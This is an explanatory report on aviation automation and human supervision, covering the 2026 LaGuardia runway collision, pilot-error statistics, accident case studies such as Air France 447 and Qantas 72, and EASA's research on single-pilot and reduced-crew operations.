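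The result is less impressive as a basis for avoiding collisions. A real aircraft could not identify which of its ten predictions was the best, and even the best was off by slightly more, on average, than the proposed separation of 0.46 kilometres. Another system, GooDFlight, does not use radio calls, yet its reported errors were 0.40 and 0.48 kilometres in two weeks where the new system's were 0.71 and 0.69. Sangeetha and colleagues could not test GooDFlight because its code was not public, but they suggest that adding radio calls might improve it too.

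The study also tested only one airport and did not connect the predictions to an aircraft's controls. At a hub, software would need to learn other aircraft's intentions mainly from the controller's instructions, which are more explicit but can change at any moment.

In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) gave language models the related task of judging from radio calls and weather reports whether a situation was dangerous. On 94 invented scenarios for a Californian airport, most set-ups scored above 0.85 on a scale where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. They designed the method for reviewing flights afterwards. It would have to be faster, and tested on far more real traffic, before an aircraft could use it to decide whether to abandon a landing.

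### The LaGuardia collision

On the night of 22 March 2026, seven emergency vehicles were heading for a troubled aircraft on the other side of runway 4. A CRJ-900 regional jet flying for Air Canada was about to land on that runway. The times below come from the NTSB's preliminary report, and the countdown uses 23:37:24 as the time of the collision.

| Seconds before the collision | The jet | The leading truck and the controller |
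|---|---|---|
| 137 | Five miles from the runway, at 1,900 feet | The controller clears the jet to land |
| 33 | At 287 feet | Red lights come on where the taxiway meets the runway; the truck is waiting 460 feet from the runway's edge |
| 20 | About 130 feet above the ground, 4,400 feet from the crossing | The controller clears the trucks to cross |
| 17 | At 87 feet, 3,700 feet from the crossing | The truck's crew reads back the clearance and drives off |
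| 12 | At 30 feet and 133 knots, 2,550 feet from the crossing | The controller instructs another aircraft, then tells the truck to stop |
| 7 | Touches down, 1,450 feet from the crossing | The truck has passed the stop line at about 24 mph |
| 4 | Brakes and reverse thrust begin | The controller tells the truck to stop again |
| 3 | Still slowing | The red lights go out |
| 2 | Nose wheel touches down, 400 feet from the crossing | The truck enters the runway at 30 mph |

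The jet was still moving at 90 knots when it hit the truck. Both pilots died and 39 other people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries.

The red lights worked as designed. They come on when an aircraft is about to land, and they go out two or three seconds before it reaches each crossing. They face the taxiway, so the truck's crew could see them but the pilots could not. The same surveillance system should also have sounded an alarm in the tower, but it could not track the trucks. None of them had a transponder to identify it and give its position. Using radar alone, the system kept merging the closely spaced vehicles and showed two targets instead of seven.

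The truck's crew heard "stop, stop, stop" but did not immediately realise the controller meant them. Their tablet showed nearby aircraft and vehicles but could not warn of a collision.

Until 17 seconds before the collision, an aircraft with its own runway sensors would have detected nothing wrong, because the trucks were standing where vehicles normally wait. If the aircraft could detect only vehicles that broadcast their position, it would not have detected the trucks at all.

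The controller radioed the trucks clearance to cross when the jet was 20 seconds from the crossing, and the jet's cockpit voice recorder captured the exchange. Software able to interpret it could have compared the trucks' clearance with the jet's, found that both were for runway 4, and started a go-around from about 130 feet. If the controller had sent the crossing clearance as a private digital message, the aircraft would not have received it.

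Three seconds later the trucks began to move. In clear air, the camera described earlier could just detect a vehicle at that distance. The weather station had reported light rain and seven miles' visibility, so a camera might have detected the trucks, although at night it could also have failed to tell apart seven vehicles parked close together. Six seconds after the clearance to cross, the jet was nearly over the start of the runway and the truck was moving at only about 10 knots. A truck at that speed can stop within a few metres, and an aircraft that went around whenever a vehicle drove towards a runway would rarely land at a busy airport.

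Twelve seconds before the collision, the truck was speeding up when it should have been preparing to stop. A go-around from 30 feet might still have worked. If the engines took five seconds to reach full thrust and the jet then climbed at 20 feet a second, it would have passed more than 100 feet above the crossing.

Sensors could not have confirmed that the truck was entering the runway until it passed the stop line, and by then the jet was touching down. In a go-around, the jet would have had less than two seconds to climb before reaching the crossing. To stop in the remaining 1,450 feet, it would have had to slow at half the acceleration of gravity, which is too much to expect on a wet runway. Braking three seconds sooner would have reduced the impact speed and might have let the truck get clear, but nobody could have relied on that.

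Runway sensors alone would therefore have given the aircraft at most a few useful seconds of warning. If it could also have interpreted the crossing clearance, it would have had good reason to go around while there was still time.

The combined system would also have to avoid false alarms. Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* gives the American rate of runway incursions, in which something is on a runway when it should not be, as 26 per million take-offs and landings so far in 2026. At that rate, an airport with 600 landings and 600 take-offs a day would have about 11 incursions a year, not all of which would endanger a landing aircraft. If the system wrongly rejected one landing in 1,000, it would cause 219 unnecessary go-arounds a year at that airport.

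Cheaper changes on the ground might have prevented the accident. The FAA had recommended transponders for emergency vehicles in May 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*. Since the accident, the FAA (2026) has set aside $16.5 million to fit transponders to about 1,900 of its own vehicles, or roughly $8,700 each. It has only encouraged airports to equip their vehicles, and the truck at LaGuardia belonged to the airport's operator.

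The NTSB had not published a probable cause or a final report by early November 2026, according to Uno TV's *Accidentes aéreos en EE.UU* (2026). In August, CBS News' *LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision* cited a government source who said two controllers had left early on the night of the collision. The preliminary report states that two controllers were on duty, as scheduled for that shift. It does not establish whether more controllers would have prevented the mistake.

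### Central control or independent aircraft

A central computer could check each clearance against the others before sending it. At LaGuardia, the red lights came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the trucks to cross, so the airport's system had already detected the landing jet. The first of the seven vehicles then took 15 seconds to reach the runway. A computer with this information could have rejected the crossing clearance without tracking the trucks and without any new equipment on the jet.

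But a central system can send the same mistake to every aircraft, and it depends on its sensors. If a driver had taken a wrong turn onto the runway without requesting clearance, the system would have had no clearance to check, and the radar might have missed the vehicle. An aircraft with its own sensors would have had a second chance to detect it.

Only one aircraft can use the runway at a time, so aircraft that decide everything for themselves would have to agree on an order and change it quickly if one of them went around. In Dhodapkar and colleagues' simulation, one run took almost half an hour of computation to settle which aircraft could enter a block of airspace. A runway conflict leaves far less time; the whole emergency at LaGuardia lasted 20 seconds.

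The best arrangement is probably for a central system to set the order of traffic and issue clearances, while each aircraft can refuse a clearance or break off a landing. Controllers and crews already work this way. At a busy airport, an aircraft that breaks off a landing needs a second landing slot and may fly into the path of departures. The rules would therefore have to specify where a pilotless aircraft goes when it breaks off, so that the controller can clear the way without asking.

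### Years of mixed traffic

Pilotless aircraft would share airports with crewed ones for decades, since airliners stay in service that long. Controllers would have to keep talking to some aircraft by radio while sending digital messages to others. Sangeetha and colleagues warn that if autonomous aircraft cannot use radio calls, human pilots may have to make allowances and leave more space around them.

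Even a few pilotless aircraft could lower the landing rate. Suppose an airport lands aircraft in side-by-side pairs at San Francisco's old rate of 54 an hour, but any pair containing a pilotless aircraft has to land at the staggered rate of 36. If 10 per cent of arrivals are pilotless and the order is random, 19 per cent of pairs contain at least one, and the average rate falls to 49.3 landings an hour. If controllers pair pilotless aircraft with each other, the rate falls only to 51.4, but they have to rearrange the queue well before the final approach.

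An airport with several runways could reserve one for pilotless aircraft, although this would leave landing slots unused whenever too few of those aircraft were arriving. It could also limit pilotless aircraft to quiet hours, which would suit cargo airlines that fly at night. But traffic can be heavy even late at night. The LaGuardia collision happened at 23:37, and Fortune (2026) reports that traffic that night was unusually heavy.

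## How good are pilots as a safeguard?

Airlines keep pilots aboard partly to catch the mistakes of machines, controllers and other pilots. Accident statistics count only the times when pilots failed, not the accidents they prevented, so they can seem to support the argument of some supporters of autonomy that pilots cause more accidents than they prevent.

### The human-error statistic

The usual figure is that human error contributes to 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents. Holbrook (2019), in the NASA presentation *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, traces this figure to a 2001 publication. He cites Uber as an example of the conclusion people draw from such figures. In 2016, while planning a network of air taxis, Uber wrote that operators seeking the safest possible service would want to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

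Human error includes mistakes by mechanics and controllers as well as pilots, and a pilotless aircraft would still depend on mechanics and controllers. *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) examined 558 mishaps on US airlines between 1983 and 2002. The share that involved pilot error fell from 42 per cent in the first five years to 25 per cent in the last five. Many of these mishaps were minor, and some happened while the aircraft was parked, so the shares are not directly comparable with the 80 per cent figure. They do show that the share involving pilot error can change a great deal.

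Investigators' methods also increase the number of accidents attributed to pilots. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the FAA, point out that pilots are often the last line of defence. An investigator who works backwards from a crash therefore tends to fault the pilots' actions and call them the cause.

A bigger flaw is that accident counts leave out the flights that pilots saved. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, compare this to a problem from the Second World War. Analysts plotted the bullet holes on returning Allied aircraft to decide where to add armour. Abraham Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident records have the opposite gap, since they omit the aircraft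 that landed safely.

Suppose 1,000 flights develop a dangerous fault, and crews save 990 of them and mishandle the other ten. Investigators would find human error in all ten accidents, but without the crews, and with nothing to replace them, there would have been 1,000 accidents.

### How often pilots deal with trouble

The best-known figures on ordinary flights are in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which the FAA and the airline industry ran jointly. The group's data included records from observers who sit in the cockpit on normal flights and note threats and errors.

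Aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20 per cent of normal flights, and bad weather on almost 60 per cent. Only one flight in ten followed the plan that the crew had originally entered into the flight computer. Malfunctions featured in more than half of the major incidents that the group reviewed, but in only 15 per cent of the accidents. This could mean that crews usually stop a malfunction from becoming an accident, or that malfunctions are less dangerous than other problems.

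Holbrook combined the 20 per cent with the human-error statistic in what he calls a thought experiment. From 2007 to 2016, the world's jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents:

accidents involving human error = 80% × 388 ≈ 310

safe flights on which pilots managed a malfunction = 20% × 243,999,612 ≈ 48.8 million

Dividing the second number by the first gives about 157,000 managed malfunctions for every accident that involved human error. NASA's team used this ratio in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, an American pilots' union. BALPA, the British pilots' union, writes that pilots intervene about 157,000 times "to keep flights safe" for each time a pilot's error contributes to an accident.

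The ratio doesn't show that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents for each one they caused. The working group defined a threat as anything that can make a flight more complex and potentially reduce safety margins, which could include minor faults. Holbrook and colleagues described these threats as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", which is a stronger claim. Most of these flights would probably have landed safely even if the crew had done very little. But BALPA is right that the calculation covers only malfunctions and omits what pilots do about weather, traffic and other people's mistakes.

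The figure is more useful as a target for automation. Suppose a computer replaced the pilots and introduced no new kinds of mistake. At best, it would prevent all 310 accidents. It would improve safety overall only if fewer than one in 157,000 malfunctions led to an accident that a pilot would have avoided. If pilots were responsible for only half of the 310, the threshold would be one in 315,000. Software could probably handle most malfunctions easily, but it would also have to handle nearly all of the unusual ones.

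Crews and controllers also often depart from published plans. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 per cent stayed within one mile of the centreline of their published arrival route and within 300 feet of its altitudes. The data don't show why. Controllers may have offered shortcuts, or crews may have avoided storms. Software that could fly only the published route could not have reproduced seven out of eight of these arrivals.

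### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people aboard, was cruising towards Perth at 37,000 feet in clear weather. According to the Australian investigators' report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending false values to other systems. Two seconds later, the autopilot disconnected and the captain took over by hand. The crew then received a stream of warnings, most of them false, including some that the aircraft was flying too slowly and others that it was flying too fast.

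The false values included the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The flight control computers compared the readings from all three units. When one reading differed sharply, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well except when two false readings came 1.2 seconds apart. Two minutes after the fault began, the computers used a false reading and pushed the nose down.

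The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew judged that more could follow, diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

The captain was flying by hand but could not prevent the pitch-down, because his commands went through the same computers. The ATSB thinks it very unlikely that this software limitation could have produced a worse outcome. The crew helped mainly afterwards, by continuing to fly the aircraft through false warnings and choosing where to land. Pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later failed to overcome repeated nose-down commands that also began with a false angle-of-attack reading, and both aircraft crashed.

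### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of birds about two minutes after taking off from LaGuardia and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew had about three and a half minutes before the aircraft came down in the Hudson River. Their checklist for a double engine failure was written for an aircraft at cruising altitude, and they had no time to finish it.

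The captain nevertheless started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that drives a generator. The NTSB (2010) finds that this preserved the aircraft's main source of electrical power and the software that protects against a stall. The NTSB also concludes that landing on the river gave the people aboard the best chance of survival. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) reports that the aircraft touched down at 125 knots, with its nose 9.5 degrees up and its wings almost level. All 155 people survived, five with serious injuries.

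The captain made a decision for which he had no prepared procedure, and the software helped him carry it out. A computer might have decided faster. In the NTSB's simulator trials, pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway in about half of the attempts, but a pilot who waited 35 seconds did not. The wait represented the time a real crew needs to recognise the failure and choose what to do. A computer could have used those 35 seconds only if it could determine that the engines would not recover. In a letter after the accident, the NTSB noted that engine sensors could detect a problem but not identify the type of damage.

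Sarter and colleagues analysed 14 accidents, including Qantas 72, which they chose because the crews prevented the worst outcome. These cases show what pilots can do in an emergency, but not how often they do it. On United Airlines flight 232, in 1989, an engine failure disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. Designers had considered this so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City. The aircraft crashed on landing, but 185 of the 296 people aboard survived.

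### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument against relying on people to supervise machines is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts they cannot work out how to automate. The operator's main jobs are then to watch the system and to take over when it fails.

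Experiments by Norman Mackworth, cited by Bainbridge, suggest that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. In one of them, the share of signals that people missed rose from about 16 per cent in the first half-hour to 26 per cent in the second. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Supervising a computer that decides faster than a person, or from more information, is even harder, because the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks reasonable.

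Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade without practice, and pilots have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. A pilot who has been watching also needs time to work out how the aircraft is behaving, which a pilot flying by hand would already know. The most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at taking over.

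Airline pilots get little practice at flying by hand. On most of the flights in Barry's study of one A319 fleet, pilots flew by hand for about four minutes. At that rate, if two pilots share the flying equally, a pilot who works 400 flights a year would fly by hand for about 13 hours. A long-haul pilot who works 50 flights a year would do so for an hour and 40 minutes.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The times below come from the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

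| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Ice crystals had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | The speed readings were valid again |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returned from his rest break |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ended |

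The automation could not determine which speed reading was correct, so, as designed, it transferred control to the pilots and stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. If the crew had kept the pitch and thrust roughly where they were, the aircraft would almost certainly have kept flying.

Instead, the first officer who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled. None of the pilots said it had stalled. At one point the first officer said he had the impression they were going extremely fast, so he may have mistaken the noise and shaking of a stall for signs of excessive speed. He kept pulling back for most of the descent.

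The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could raise the speed enough to start the warning again.

The crew of Air France 447 had almost a minute longer to respond than the crew of US Airways 1549, and they had working engines, but they did not understand the problem. The BEA found that they had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings there.

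The Air France flight began to go wrong in much the same way as Qantas 72. Both aircraft were A330s whose autopilots disconnected because of bad data, and both crews then heard confusing warnings. But the Qantas captain was at the controls in daylight and clear weather, while the Air France captain was resting and his first officers were flying at night among storms. Two flights are too few to show which of these differences mattered. The BEA also studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and the closely related A340s lost their speed readings. The crew kept control in every case, and none of the 13 flights appears in any count of accidents.

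### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people aboard, was landing at San Francisco in good weather. The runway's glide slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent without it. The aircraft was too high. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that started a climb, because the target altitude was still set to 3,000 feet. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

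On the 777, this combination left the autothrottle switched on but no longer controlling the speed. The pilot later told investigators that he thought it was maintaining speed, according to the aviation magazine Wings. The NTSB gave these figures at a briefing two days after the accident:

| Seconds before impact | Height | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 500 feet | 134 knots |
| 16 | 200 feet | 118 knots |
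| 8 | 125 feet | 112 knots, as the thrust levers began to move forward |
| 3 | | 103 knots |

The target speed was 137 knots. The engines were at idle and needed several seconds to produce full thrust, so eight seconds was not enough time. The tail hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

Three pilots were in the cockpit, including an instructor, and each could see the speed display. Nobody moved the thrust levers until the speed was 25 knots below the target. Extra people did not guarantee better monitoring here. We can't conclude much from this case about whether one pilot would be enough, a question the European regulator EASA has since studied.

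The working group found similar weaknesses in the accidents it reviewed. Pilots were not following what the aircraft was doing in more than half of them, made errors while flying by hand in over 60 per cent, and selected the wrong mode in 27 per cent. According to Wings, the group studied 26 accidents in which automation played a role, so 27 per cent is about seven accidents. The sample cannot show how common these errors are in accidents generally.

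In its data from normal flights, crews went around from only 3 per cent of unstable approaches, such as those flown too fast or too high, although going around is the standard way to escape a bad approach. They landed from the other 97 per cent, and most of these landings were within all limits. In 98 per cent of the go-arounds, however, the crew exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

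### Experiments on monitoring, surprise and skill

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 24 non-pilots on a simulated flying task. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about 33 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it varied. This difference disappeared in a second experiment, where participants had only the gauges to watch.

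People seem to stop checking a system that behaves consistently when they have other tasks. This is worrying for airliners, because their automation is far more consistent than the system in the experiment and their pilots have many other tasks. Professional pilots might monitor better than the participants did, but they also have to stay alert for failures that may not come for years.

Surprise makes even a practised manoeuvre harder. Landman and colleagues (2017) asked 20 airline pilots who had practised stall recovery to perform it in a moving simulator, once when they expected the stall and once when they did not. The pilots had more trouble following the steps when the stall surprised them. A pilot who passes a test with a scheduled stall may therefore do worse when one happens unexpectedly on a real flight.

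Long-haul pilots get less practice at flying by hand than short-haul pilots. When Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator, the long-haul pilots followed the guidance beams less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The study compared existing groups rather than assigning pilots to more or less practice, so other differences between the fleets may have contributed.

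Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The Air France crew had to recognise an instrument failure before they could choose the right way to fly.

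Newer forms of automation have not removed these problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which draws on research in fields including medicine and aviation, reports that people who oversee AI systems can miss wrong outputs, fail to intervene effectively, and introduce their own errors and biases.

### Making pilots better supervisors

The most direct remedy is for pilots to fly by hand more often. The working group recommended that airlines give pilots chances to practise and test their skills. One airline had already added a simulator session for every pilot and changed its policy to encourage hand flying. But trainers told the group that the standard hand-flown exercises are repetitive and well known, so a pilot can pass them without being ready for anything else. Practising unexpected failures would be more useful. ACT ARC (2017), an FAA advisory committee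 on airline training, also recommended that airlines write procedures for when an automatic system disengages unexpectedly.

Busy airports are a poor place to practise flying by hand. Precise spacing and complicated arrival routes both favour using the autopilot, and the working group expected future operations to rely on it more. Using automation to fit in more flights would therefore give pilots fewer chances to practise. Crews could fly by hand at quieter times, but those who mostly use congested hubs would need more time in simulators.

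Clearer displays could help pilots notice problems sooner. The National Research Council's *Human Factors* warns that automation which compensates for a malfunction can hide it from the crew. Displays should show what the automation is doing, especially when it stops doing something. An alert that the autothrottle was no longer controlling speed might have saved Asiana 214. The working group also wanted fewer autopilot modes, because pilots have to remember how each one behaves.

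Some airlines require pilots to call out every mode change. Observers in the cockpit found that correct callouts did not fully prevent confusion. Crews avoided confusion by working out what the automation would do next, which took more knowledge and discussion than the standard procedures required.

Another way to keep pilots alert is to give them back part of the task, such as hand-flying part of a descent. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), people who took over the gauge-monitoring task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. Unrelated work, such as filling in forms, could worsen pilots' monitoring, because people in the earlier experiments monitored poorly only when they had other tasks.

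### When does a supervisor add safety?

Gaube and colleagues argue that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to correct it. Without both, oversight creates an "illusion of human control", in which someone has the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm. The captain of US Airways 1549 had understanding and control. The Qantas captain knew that something was wrong, but for a moment his aircraft responded to a faulty reading instead of his commands. The Air France and Asiana crews had working controls but did not understand in time what was happening.

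Supervisors also need enough time to notice a mistake. The pilots whose jet hit the fire truck at LaGuardia had 20 seconds to notice the conflicting clearance while they were busy landing. An alarm in the cockpit would have made them a much better safeguard.

Even a good supervisor sometimes interferes when the automation was working correctly. The overall benefit is:

accidents prevented = f × c − h

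Here f is the number of accidents per million flights that the automation would have on its own, c is the share of those accidents that the supervisor would prevent, and h is the number of accidents per million flights that the supervisor would cause. Suppose c is 60 per cent and h is 1. If the automation alone would have 10 accidents per million flights, the supervisor prevents 6 and causes 1, so there are 5 fewer accidents overall. If better automation would have only 1, the supervisor prevents 0.6 and causes 1, so the flights would be safer without supervision.

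These values are illustrative, though Holbrook's figures imply about 1.3 accidents involving human error per million flights, so an h of 1 is not unreasonably high. For someone who only supervises, h could be lower. But c would probably fall as the automation improved, because supervisors would have less practice and less reason to pay attention. Nobody has measured f for an autonomous airliner, so we can't yet say which side of the line one would fall on.

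Supervisors are most likely to improve safety when a problem develops over minutes, they have information from a source other than the failed system, and their controls still work. They add little beyond the appearance of safety when they have to watch a reliable system for hours and then correct a rare failure within a few seconds.

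## Can one pilot or a ground supervisor replace a crew of two?

Airlines could move from two pilots on board to none in steps. The first would be extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone in cruise while the other sleeps. The second would be single-pilot operations (SiPO), with only one pilot on board from take-off to landing. After that, a remote pilot could command one aircraft from the ground, or one supervisor could look after several.

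| Arrangement | At the controls in cruise | At the controls for landing | On the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's crew | Two pilots | Two pilots | Nobody |
| eMCO | One pilot, with another asleep | Two pilots | Nobody |
| SiPO | One pilot | One pilot | Possibly an operator who can help |
| Remote pilot | Nobody | Nobody | One pilot per aircraft |
| Remote supervisor | Nobody | Nobody | One person for several aircraft |

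EASA, the European regulator, currently requires two pilots at the controls on commercial flights by any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. As a small exception, one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), the rest period would last two to two and a half hours.

Aircraft manufacturers asked EASA to consider both eMCO and SiPO. EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, and published it in June 2025. The main question was whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed thousands of pilots and ran two simulator experiments. The manufacturers did not share details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers had to judge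 eMCO largely on today's cockpits.

### Waking up to an engine fire

A pilot who has just woken up thinks less clearly, a state called sleep inertia that earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested its effects on five crews in an A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. Later, the first officer slept in his cockpit seat while the captain flew alone.

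Two crews completed the planned rest period of two and a half hours. For the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The first two crews faced the same problems about 40 minutes after the rest period ended.

| Average time after the fire warning | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
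|---|---|---|
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The crews with a newly woken pilot released the extinguishers almost as quickly as the others. One of these crews took 11 minutes to clear the warning, which accounts for much of the difference in the last row. The researchers did not consider clearing the warning urgent. In one crew, the first officer felt unfit to act, so the captain did both pilots' jobs and checked his own work as well as he could.

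This was a fairly mild test of sleep inertia. Two of the three first officers who were woken early had their sleep recorded, and both woke from light sleep. Waking from deep sleep, or in the middle of the night, would probably have impaired them more. Sleep inertia also tends to affect accuracy more than speed, and the experiment mainly measured speed. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly both versions but recruited only five in ten months, too few for a statistical comparison.

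The pilot who stayed awake may be the greater concern. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start probably contributed, and the captains could not use their usual remedies, such as coffee and food. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the experiment can't show how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

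The report's conclusion describes workload as higher during the rest period, but the captains' ratings were mostly lower than before the rest began. The captains also reported boredom, which fits the lower ratings. One captain suggested that in an emergency, the pilot who had been flying alone might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

### Deciding when to call for help

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine other crews in an A350 simulator in Munich. The pilot in command stayed awake elsewhere in the building while the other pilot flew alone. Each crew flew two scenarios. In one, a passenger fell ill off the coast of Portugal, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. Lisbon, the most obvious place to land, closed because of strong crosswinds. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the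 other.

The pilots who had flown alone rated the mental demand from 0 to 10. The table gives the median ratings.

| Scenario | Before the other pilot could help | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ill passenger | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Hydraulic failures | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Most pilots found the hydraulic failures hard work, although two of the nine rated their workload while alone at zero. The drop in ratings from 7.9 to 6.8 doesn't show how much a second pilot helped, because the pilot flying had usually completed the main checklists by the time the other could take part. As in the A320 experiment, no crew flew the scenario with two pilots throughout.

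No rule determined when to call the other pilot back for the ill passenger, so pilots had more room for judgement. Four called early because they expected their workload to rise. The other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Three of those five had already chosen a diversion airport by themselves, and one of the three chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. That crew found the mistake only when both pilots reviewed the decision together. In another crew, it was the returning captain who first chose Lisbon.

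Pilots who returned to the cockpit were supposed to wait 15 minutes after the call before touching the controls or joining in decisions. In 11 of the 18 runs, they did not. They had not actually slept, so they had good reason to feel alert. A pilot who had slept might be more willing to wait, but people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia and may think they have recovered when they have not.

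### What the second pilot provides

A sleeping pilot cannot notice that the other pilot has become ill. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites an older simulation in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds to recognise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. If a flight attendant checked the cockpit every 15 minutes instead, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would be discovered after seven and a half minutes on average. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew to make these checks.

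Cameras can detect drowsiness from the movement of a pilot's eyelids, but they may not work reliably if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light is poor. A system could also watch for illogical inputs, though pilots may make no inputs for long periods in cruise. Pilots could also be required to press a button regularly, as train drivers do. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A human colleague can notice sweating or odd behaviour and ask what is wrong.

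Partial incapacitation may be common. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) estimates from the project's survey of pilots that crew members notice it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or on one ten-hour flight in 50. However, the survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and many respondents seem to have included tiredness.

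The second pilot also catches mistakes, like the choice of Lisbon. Software could check predictable tasks, such as entering a route, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace a colleague's check on every decision. A pilot who reviews their own decision may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

Letting one pilot rest while the other flies also creates practical problems. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act effectively for only about 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask. The pilot flying would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go on average only a little more than two hours between toilet breaks.

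### What EASA's study concluded

The study used the current cockpit as its reference. It concluded that, within the limits of the research, equal safety between one pilot and two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in Gilbert, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*). This leaves open whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe, because the researchers had not seen the systems that manufacturers hoped would make up for the second pilot, and experiments with 14 crews could not measure accident rates. But anyone who wants to remove a pilot now has to show that the replacement works.

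EASA had already decided in its January 2025 safety plan that new cockpit technology must come before any change in crew numbers. Gilbert describes its longer-term aim as a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors pilots' performance and alertness, and protects against security threats. Manufacturers would first have to prove its safety benefits on normal flights with two pilots. This order is sensible because the second pilot would still be awake when the new system missed something. EASA also has a rulemaking task for eMCO, but the task description gives no date for new rules.

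### One pilot from take-off to landing

Single-pilot flying is already normal in small aircraft, and some business jets, such as the HondaJet, are certified for it. But regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because they carry fewer people. Rutten and colleagues therefore reject simply applying the same rules to today's airliners.

Researchers have considered three ways to replace the second pilot. A flight attendant or a pilot travelling as a passenger could act as a backup, but somebody suitable would have to be on every flight and stay in practice. A ground operator could help throughout the flight, but assigning one to each aircraft would save no staff. The third option is automation, alone or with a ground operator who helps only when needed.

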